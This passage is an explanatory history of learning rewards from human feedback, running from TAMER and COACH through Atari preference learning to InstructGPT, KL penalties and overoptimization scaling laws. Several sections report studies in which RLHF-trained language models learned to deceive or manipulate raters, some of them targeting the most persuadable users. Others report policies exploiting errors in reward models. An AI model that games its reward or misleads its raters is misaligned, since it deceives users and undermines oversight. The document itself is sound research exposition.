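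For language models, they suggest a game in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and the assistant talks to it over several turns. Another model, which can see the task, then judges the result. The assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and would gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would still mark the task as unfinished. For code, hidden tests could replace the judge. But a judging model can be wrong, unlike the Minecraft program, which has the plan and can count the blocks. An assistant trained on the judge's scores might learn to fool the judge instead.

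### Guarantees, and a condition on them

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues presented the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant also sees. The researchers measure performance by assistance regret, the gap between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight.

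There are too many pairs of policies to check one by one. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5^10 × 5^5, or about 30 billion. Their algorithms avoid this search but guarantee only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Over T rounds, the shortfall from that fraction grows no faster than about T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is 1,000 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and the per-round figure keeps falling. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, the bound improves to the square root of T, or 0.01 per round in the same example. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

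The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, one that rarely changes strategy, so that the assistant can catch up. The other condition, which matters more for value learning, is that the person's preferences may change from round to round, but their whole sequence must be fixed before the game begins. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a system that changes what people want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that if preferences can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits to how well anyone can learn to assist.

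### Influence on the people who judge

In an assistance game, the assistant's payoff depends on what the person really wants, so deceiving her does not by itself raise that payoff. In RLHF, the reward comes instead from what people say about the system's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues observed that when an agent learns its reward while maximizing it, people's feedback becomes something for it to optimize.

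In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users when this raised the ratings. When only a small minority of users could be swayed, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest, which makes the problem hard to find by checking average conversations.

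In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave human judges a few minutes to decide whether models' answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead, but after RLHF they were better at convincing the judges and no better at the tasks, and the judges accepted more wrong answers.

In both experiments, the ratings failed to reflect a fact, such as whether the program worked. More careful judges or hidden tests could in principle establish that fact. Such errors are harder to detect when the system changes the person's values, because her later ratings may then be sincere.

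Suppose an assistant can arrange either an evening out, which a user would rate 5, or an evening of television, which she would rate 3. If it suggests television every night for a month, she comes to love it and rates it 9. An assistant judged by her later values will try to change her tastes. Judging it by her present values removes that incentive, but also leaves it no reason to help her acquire a taste she would be glad to have, such as one for music.

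In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues argued that methods that treat preferences as fixed can implicitly reward a system for influencing those preferences in ways people may not want. They compared eight definitions of serving someone whose values change, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be of much use. Hibbard's earlier design, with its fixed raters and later updates, had the same problem.

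## Reward models trained alongside the policy, 2008 to 2018

An assistance game assumes that a person knows her own reward function exactly. Engineers training robots and game-playing programs assumed only that people can recognize good behaviour when they see it. In their systems, a person judges what the machine does, and the machine learns from those judgements as it acts. Between 2008 and 2018, researchers made this work on increasingly difficult tasks. They also tried finishing the learned reward before training the machine on it, as the two-stage picture would suggest, and the results were much worse in several tasks.

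### A trainer who rates each move

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, let people train a Tetris player by rating its moves as it played. The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Apprenticeship learning needs someone who can perform the task, but a TAMER trainer only has to tell good play from bad. The program repeats a short loop:

1. For each place where the falling piece could land, it works out how the board would change, for example in the heights of the columns or the number of holes.
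2. It predicts how the trainer would rate each change and makes the move with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer rates the move, it shifts its predictions towards that rating. If she does nothing, it leaves them alone.

The program predicts the trainer's rating as a weighted sum of the changes, then adjusts each weight by a step size times the error times the corresponding change. Suppose the weight on holes is 0, the step size is 0.1, and the program makes a move that adds 2 holes. It predicts a rating of 0, but the trainer gives −1, so the error is −1. The weight becomes 0 + 0.1 × (−1) × 2 = −0.2, and the program now predicts a rating of −0.4 for the next move that adds 2 holes.

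The program chooses each move only to maximize the rating for that move. A project page at the University of Texas at Austin describes this as a discount factor of 0, so later ratings don't count. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers consider a move's long-term effects when they rate it. Christiano's approval-directed agent, which he proposed six years later, chooses actions in much the same way.

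Nine people trained the program, four of them with no background in computer science. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. The fastest of the earlier learning programs that Knox and Stone listed for comparison cleared 5 by then, and the others were still playing at random after 100 games. With enough practice, though, some of those programs did far better, and the best cleared more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games.

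Knox and Stone expected the trainer's ratings to keep changing, because people raise their standards as a learner improves. The program therefore needed a method that gives recent ratings more weight. Most trainers stopped rating by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program any further, and it kept playing with the predictions it had. TAMER had a separate objective that it used from the first move, but that objective wasn't finished until the trainer stopped rating.

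### Ratings that depend on the learner

Rising standards could simply mean that trainers become tired or stricter over time. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would rate the same action differently depending on what the learner had done before.

Researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green. An "alright" dog avoided it but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. People rated every step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance, and it took the "alright" route in the third round whatever it had done in the first two.

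| The dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating of the first step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three cases, but people rewarded it when it improved on bad behaviour and punished it otherwise. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a rating resembles what reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

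> A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then behaving as usual, and V(s) is the expected total from behaving as usual throughout. Suppose the household robot can ignore a messy room, tidy half of it or tidy all of it, with values of 0, 1 and 2. If it usually ignores the room, tidying half has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1. Once it usually tidies the whole room, tidying half has an advantage of 1 − 2 = −1. The advantage explains why ratings change sign better than it explains their size. A dog that always takes the "alright" route should get a rating of about 0 for taking it again, but people gave −18.3.

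Ratings of this kind can't come from one fixed reward function, which would give the same step the same score each time. They are also risky to maximize. In the experiment, misbehaving for two rounds raised the rating of the next step by about 28 points. A learner that maximized its total rating over a long period could therefore gain by repeatedly behaving badly and then improving, which makes the process riggable in the sense Armstrong and colleagues later defined. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that treated people's feedback as reward fell into such cycles.

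The COACH algorithm keeps no model of the reward. Positive feedback makes the robot more likely to repeat what it just did, and negative feedback makes it less likely. Its developers compared it with TAMER on a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of them trained five behaviours with COACH, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget them.

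In one test, the trainer rewarded the TAMER robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. TAMER's estimate of the reward for staying was large, so the smaller single reward lowered that estimate below the one for driving. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. A follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

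COACH drops the separate objective altogether, and the robot learns only from behaviour that somebody has watched and judged.

### Comparing clips while the policy trains

A person cannot watch everything a system does when it needs thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to stand in for the person most of the time. One aim, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, which presented the method to a wider audience, was to remove the need for people to write goal functions.

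Three processes run at once:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or says she can't tell.
3. The reward model, also a neural network, adjusts its predictions to fit the comparisons collected so far.

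As the policy's behaviour changes, people compare new clips, and their comparisons change the reward that the policy is learning to maximize. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. To find informative pairs of clips, they trained several reward models and picked pairs for which the models' predictions differed, but in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

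To turn choices into rewards, the method assumes that people usually prefer the clip with the higher total:

> P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. This is the noisily rational model of human error from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to pairs of clips. Training then reduces the following loss, summed over all comparisons:

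> loss = − Σ [ μ(A) · ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) · ln P(B preferred to A) ]

If the person picks A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are one half.

In the shooting game BeamRider, suppose clip A shows the player hitting an enemy ship and clip B shows the player being hit. The reward model predicts total rewards of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, a gap of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is then e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.2), or about 0.73. If she picks B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If she picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and training widens the gap. A gap of 3 would raise the probability to 0.95 and reduce the loss to 0.05.

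People also press the wrong key. If the gap had grown to 10, one mistaken choice of B would add 10 to the loss and could distort the model badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which reduces the loss for that mistake to about 3. This assumption accounts for occasional slips but not for a bias that everyone shares. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark, warned that the formula may give poor estimates of people's preferences because it doesn't model each person's particular biases.

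### Backflips, Atari and an hour of human time

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real score from the system. Contractors read a short description of each task and then compared clips, taking 3 to 5 seconds for most answers. The researchers also ran versions in which a program made the comparisons by checking the real score, to see how the method performed without human error.

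With 700 human comparisons per robotics task, the policies did nearly as well as ones trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, they did slightly better than the real-reward policies, perhaps because the learned reward also included credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. In one task, a four-legged robot learned better from people than from the program. The contractors had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this instruction was a useful hint.

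Results were more mixed in the Atari games, where people made 5,500 comparisons for each game. In the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm, because people rewarded progress towards overtaking a car. In Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the policy never got past the first level. Each result with human raters came from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

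The method also worked for behaviours that had no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in under an hour. A backflip would be hard to define in a reward function or to demonstrate with that body, but a person can easily see which of two attempts is better.

Christiano and colleagues described their method as a case of the assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. It is a very limited case, because the policy doesn't reason about what the person knows or choose actions to learn more about her wishes. It is trained to maximize the current estimate of her reward function, and the system replaces that estimate as new comparisons arrive.

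### All the comparisons at the start

For the Atari games, the normal schedule began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy. The rest came during training, at a rate that fell to about half its initial level after 5 million frames. The reward model learned from only the most recent 3,000 comparisons, to give enough weight to the policy's latest behaviour. By the end of a run, many of the early judgements had therefore dropped out of its training data.

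In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start instead, as in the two-stage picture, and the policy performed poorly. In Pong, a simple table tennis video game, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The problem in this test was the choice of clips, since the program made the comparisons and misjudged none of them. As a policy learns, it reaches situations that an untrained player never does, and a reward model trained only on early play captures only part of the real reward. An untrained Pong player presumably misses the ball far more often than it wins a point, so its clips contain much more evidence about losing than about winning. If the reward depends only on not missing, a policy can maximize it by rallying endlessly.

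The same kind of gap in the data led the household robot to choose plan C, which shut the cat outside. With interleaved training, the family could see a clip of the cat on the doorstep once the robot started using this plan, and they could rate it poorly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally have to give feedback as the policy learns.

### Nine Atari games and a frozen reward model

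The Pong test did not show whether a reward model would be safe to reuse if people had corrected it throughout a training run. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this as part of a larger study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) kept six of the earlier games and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which a player has to explore a long way before finding any reward. A policy that starts at random produces little worth comparing in these three games, so the policy first learned to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. People or a scoring program then compared clips of its play, the reward model learned from the comparisons, and the policy practised against the reward model for 100,000 steps. This cycle repeated 500 times. The fullest schedule used 6,800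 comparisons, whose clips contained at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps.

In some runs, the system also made its own comparisons by pairing clips of the tester with clips of early play and marking the tester's as better. The table shows average scores for these runs, with the program as judge, and for a similar agent trained on the real score.

| Game | Expert tester | Learned reward | Real score |
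|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues reported that their method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and did better than the human tester in Pong and Enduro, though the tester lost at Pong on average. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress.

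The low score in Seaquest, a submarine game, was partly due to comparisons not recording how much better one clip is than another. A choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100, so the reward model learns the size of the difference only if it sees clips with rewards in between. In Seaquest, it failed to learn how much more the player gets for collecting divers and bringing them to the surface than for shooting enemies.

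When people replaced the program as judges, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the time, which had little effect except in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but like the people who trained the virtual dog, they seem to have used their answers to steer the learner. They marked down clips in which the player died, though the real score has no penalty for this, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes let a ball go to get an easy hit after the restart.

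Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the first in any game, even though the frozen model already contained everything it had learned in a complete run. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded.

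This result is worse for the two-stage picture than the Pong test was. In Pong, one could blame a reward model that had seen only beginners. These models had each trained a successful policy, with corrections at every stage. But the corrections covered only what that policy had tried, and a new policy could take a different route and find errors that nobody had needed to fix. (Later experiments on language models measured how this gap grows as optimization continues.)

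The first policies found loopholes too. Their scores sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, then recovered as new comparisons corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that continued feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. That conclusion depends on judges who can see that something is wrong, so it wouldn't carry over to raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct, however often they give feedback.

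### Separating what to achieve from how to achieve it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argued for keeping the reward model, although doing without one, as COACH did, may seem simpler if it needs constant correction. The paper's research agenda divides the problem into two parts that proceed at the same time. The reward model learns what to achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it.

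Leike and colleagues gave several reasons for separating the reward model from the policy. A reward model can score millions of steps that no person has time to watch. The person has to judge only results, and the policy works out which of its actions led to them. With TAMER or COACH, the person has to work that out herself, so the learner is unlikely to find strategies that she wouldn't have recognized as promising. (Leike and colleagues granted that such short-sighted learners may be safer in some ways, because they have no incentive to carry out long-term plans.) When something goes wrong, engineers can also check whether the reward model misjudged the behaviour or the policy failed to earn the reward. And they can replace the policy's learning algorithm with a better one while keeping the rest of the setup.

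The last of these advantages is limited, because engineers can keep the arrangement of parts when they switch to a better algorithm, but people have to start judging again. Ibarz and colleagues had shown that a new policy trained against an existing reward model can exploit its loopholes, even with the same algorithm, and a stronger algorithm would presumably search for them more thoroughly. Leike and colleagues reproduced that result and recommended continuing feedback as one remedy.

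Leike and colleagues' 2018 argument for reward modeling assumes that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They also gave a short proof that a suitable reward function exists for any goal that some policy can achieve. The function rewards only the histories in which the system behaves as the user wants, so any policy that earns the most possible reward behaves well. The proof doesn't show how to find this function, and they acknowledged that a real reward model might not be able to represent it or learn it from a reasonable amount of data. They called exploitation of the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

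The agenda aimed to let one user tell one system what she intends for the task at hand, which is a narrower goal than learning human values as a whole. It left aside whose preferences should count and how to combine them. This makes it closer to Christiano's narrow value learning than to the ambitious kind.

For tasks that people can't judge unaided, Leike and colleagues proposed using systems trained on easier tasks to help with the evaluation. Someone training a system to write a fantasy novel would otherwise have to read every draft. Assistants could summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. People could train each assistant with a separate reward model. The researchers didn't know whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow or shrink as people repeated this process with increasingly capable systems.

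Continuing feedback also comes after the event. The family can mark down a clip of the cat outside only after the robot has put it there. This delay is harmless in an Atari game, but Leike and colleagues pointed out that some real-world outcomes are too harmful to allow even once. They suggested letting the system plan with a model of the world, so that it could get feedback on an outcome before causing it. This only works if the system can predict the outcome and show it in a form people understand.

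### A long series of short maximizations

The three features of the two-stage picture separate these methods more clearly than their results do.

| Method | Is the objective separate? | Is it finished before use? | What does the system maximize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Yes | No | The predicted rating of the next action |
| COACH | No | No | No stored score; feedback adjusts the policy directly |
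| Interleaved reward model | Yes | No | The total predicted reward |
| Frozen reward model | Yes | Yes | The total predicted reward |

The last two rows differ only in whether the objective is finished. Interleaved training does not weaken the policy's optimization of predicted reward. In the Atari study, the reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time while the policy learned to maximize it, so each run was a long series of small two-stage cycles. The policy could exploit an error for a while, but people or the scoring program usually evaluated the resulting behavior before the exploitation had gone very far.

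How soon people see the policy exploiting an error depends on how often it does so. Suppose they compare 100 random pairs of clips after each cycle, or 200 clips in total. If the policy exploits an error in one clip out of 20, they are almost certain to see an example. If it does so in one clip out of 1,000, the chance is only about 18%. Ibarz and colleagues expected people to catch exploitation once it made up a significant part of the policy's behaviour. That is reassuring for a game, but less so for something a household robot should never do.

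The corrections also stop when training stops, so later complaints don't change the policy unless someone starts training again. Interleaving reward learning with policy training means the objective is finished when training ends, rather than before the policy starts learning.

Someone has to remain available to label clips while the reward model is trained alongside the policy. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, one contractor's departure from the usual schedule made a simulated robot's progress irregular. The 6,800 comparisons in the Atari study took about nine hours of human work, at an estimated 750 an hour. But people labelled new clips only about every six hours, after roughly 12 cycles, so a run of 500 cycles spread that work over about ten days.

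## Learned rewards in language-model training, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied the Atari method to language models, and the need to keep labellers on hand throughout a run became a serious obstacle. Collecting fresh judgements during training gave them their best summaries, but the system for gathering the judgements was so hard to run that they decided to collect them in batches instead and freeze the reward model between batches. With a single batch, training returns to the learn-then-maximize picture. Later developers repeated the batches or merged the reward model with the policy.

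### Fresh labels and their cost

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a text-prediction network with 774 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Two of their four tasks were to continue a book passage in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and the other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy learned to produce text that the reward model scored highly.

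In the offline version of the experiment, labellers judged only the original model's outputs, and the reward model stayed frozen after that. In the online version, they also judged the policy's outputs as it trained, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Labellers then compared the two policies' outputs.

| Task | Judgements used in each version | How often labellers preferred the online policy |
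|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% |

Fresh judgements made almost no difference to style. Ziegler and colleagues thought this might be because a model that has learned to predict text needs very few examples to tell positive writing from negative. Fresh judgements did matter for summaries, and the offline policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate. (The paper's introduction gives the online policy's share for Reddit as 71%.) The two policies also differed on an automatic measure of summary quality, but the researchers warned that this difference could be largely noise, because training runs vary and they couldn't repeat many of them.

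The online policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases, but slightly preferred a program that copied the first three sentences of every text. They were told to penalize inaccuracy but were given no instructions about copying. Some of them probably checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate, so more labels of the same kind would only have rewarded more copying. The check was fairly good, since 26 of 30 copied Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model that had learned to imitate human summaries.

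Ziegler and colleagues blamed the online setting for their failure to notice. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole run, and they often had to switch to offline training to find it. They therefore planned to collect a batch of judgements, train a reward model on it, freeze that model while the policy trained, then collect another batch on the new policy's outputs.

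In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected labels in batches, which gave them time to train the labellers, answer their questions in a shared chat room and check their work. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the original human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation. The results show that batches were good enough when the labels were careful, but not that batches are better than fresh labels, since the team also used larger models and a modified algorithm.

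The study also found that maximizing a learned objective worked better than maximizing a hand-written one, ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE and the reward models to pick the highest-scoring summary from a growing number of candidates. The summaries picked by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those picked by the reward models.

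### The three steps of InstructGPT

In 2022 OpenAI extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained a family of models called InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Labellers write good answers to prompts, and the language model GPT-3 learns to imitate them.
2. Labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which of any two they would prefer.
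3. The model from step 1 answers new prompts, and PPO, the algorithm that failed in Minecraft, adjusts it to raise the reward model's score.

Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gave 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that developers can repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers each time, but most of their own comparisons came from models that had been through only step 1. The objective was therefore separate and nearly finished before the policy began to maximize it. Even so, labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, as did other labellers who had produced none of the training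 data.

The reward model was meant to represent much less than the Û of the early proposals. Ouyang and colleagues said that it captured the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly some 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and did not claim that it captured human values. It also didn't capture everything the researchers wanted. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, to avoid some difficult design decisions, but in the final evaluation they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because they really cared about those.

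Training episodes were also short, each consisting of one prompt, one answer and one score. The reward did not depend on what happened to the user afterward, so training did not directly reward plans with delayed benefits. After training, the policy answered users with no reward model to consult.

### A price on leaving the starting model

All three OpenAI studies also changed what the policy maximizes. In place of the reward model's score r, it receives

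> R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, ρ(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty for that answer is β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. The average of ln(π(y | x)/ρ(y | x)) over the policy's own answers is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

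Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from settling on one kind of answer, and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues had asked people to judge only how cheerful or descriptive a passage was, and they relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The starting model, which had learned from a great deal of human writing, in effect supplied the part of the objective that was missing from the reward.

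With this penalty, the best possible policy no longer takes the top-scoring answer every time. It has the form

> π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

In the household robot example, the learned score is 2 points for plan B and 4 points for plan C, which shuts the cat out. In this version, the robot starts out imitating the family, who shut the cat out only once in 1,000 times.

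| Strength of the penalty, β | How often the best policy picks plan C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 96% |
| No penalty | 100% |

With a strong penalty, the robot stays close to the family's habits, which protects the cat even though the score doesn't account for it. But the penalty applies to all departures from those habits, whether or not they are mistakes. If plan C had been a clever way to tidy 4 rooms with the cat asleep on the sofa, the robot would have avoided it just as firmly. The cat also loses this protection rather suddenly as β falls.

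A budget of a few nats can also allow a large change in behavior. If the starting policy picks plan C once in 1,000 times, a policy that always picks it is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, away. Ziegler and colleagues let their policy move 10 nats for the cheerful style and 6 for the descriptive one. Within 10 nats, a policy can switch entirely to a kind of answer that the starting model gave about once in 22,000 times.

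So the penalty limits the third feature of the two-stage picture without removing it. The system still maximizes, but the quantity it maximizes includes a deduction for moving away from human-like behaviour. How much protection this gives depends on how true quality changes during optimization.

### How true quality rises and falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse even as the reward model predicted improvement, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

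Measuring this curve properly takes far more human judgements than anyone could afford to buy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human labellers. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized policies against a small model and scored the results with the large one, treating its score as true quality.

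They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-n, leaves the policy as it is: it writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, true quality followed these two curves, starting from 0:

> best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)
>
> reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constant a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, d depends only on the number of answers, n, because the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

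If a = 1 and b = 0.1, for example, quality under best-of-n is d − 0.1d². It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to 0 at d = 10. Beyond that, the answers are worse than they would be without any optimization.

| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Choosing among more answers helps less and less, and with these constants it would take about 200 billion answers to reach the peak. With a worse reward model, the peak comes much sooner. If b = 0.25, it comes at d = 2, or about 150 answers, and choosing among more than that makes the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

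The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently, but a policy can move much further along it. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality peaks at 1.4 when d = 2.7 and is back to 0 at d = 7.4. Distances aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted true quality against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

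Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the true quality a policy could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but it didn't exploit the reward model more than the smaller policy did. That is mildly reassuring about bigger models, though Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes. They also said none of their systems was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

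Their result on the penalty is less comforting. In reinforcement learning, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty had slowed it down. The penalty worked like stopping the training early. It could keep a policy from going past the peak but could not raise the peak. (They cautioned that this finding might depend heavily on the training settings.)

The curves reflect two kinds of error in the reward model. The first is random noise. If the noise is independent of true quality and varies as much, about half of any gain in the predicted score is real. The prediction is then too optimistic, but true quality still rises. The second kind is needed to explain why quality falls. Gao and colleagues think it arises mostly because the policy's answers come to differ from those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that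 data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher, however long they get. The summarization reward models were biased toward length in this way. When a person improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Because the large reward model stood in for people, the curves don't measure any gap between what people choose and what they want, which can arise, for example, when a policy learns to mislead its raters. With real labellers, this gap adds to the one the curves do measure.

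### Why a good test result is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons it wasn't trained on. A theorem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a low average error on such data doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the average weights each answer by how common it is in the data, and training the policy changes how common each answer is.

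In the robot's case, suppose that plan C makes up 1 in 1,000 of the plans in the data, and that the learned score overrates C by 5 points but rates every other plan correctly. The average error across the data is only 5/1,000, or 0.005 points. But a robot that always picks the top-scoring plan always picks C, so the average error on the plans it picks is 5 points.

If a policy makes no plan more than c times as common as it is in the data, the reward model's average error on the policy's plans is at most c times its average error on the data. Best-of-n sampling makes no plan more than n times as common. With an average error of 0.005 on the data, the limit is therefore 0.08 when choosing from 16 plans and 5 when choosing from 1,000. This is why light optimization against an imperfect reward model is fairly safe, while heavy optimization against the same model can fail.

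Making a learned reward more accurate helps, but slowly. If its average error is ε, its error on a plan that makes up a share p of the data can be as large as ε/p. In a household with a handful of plans, ε can be made small enough to keep the error low on all of them. A language model can produce an astronomical number of answers, nearly all of them absent from any data set, and the test does not measure the error on those. Finding out which answers the policy has moved towards and having people judge them does help.

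### Weekly rounds

Gao and colleagues worked out what this might be worth. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula gives

> R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

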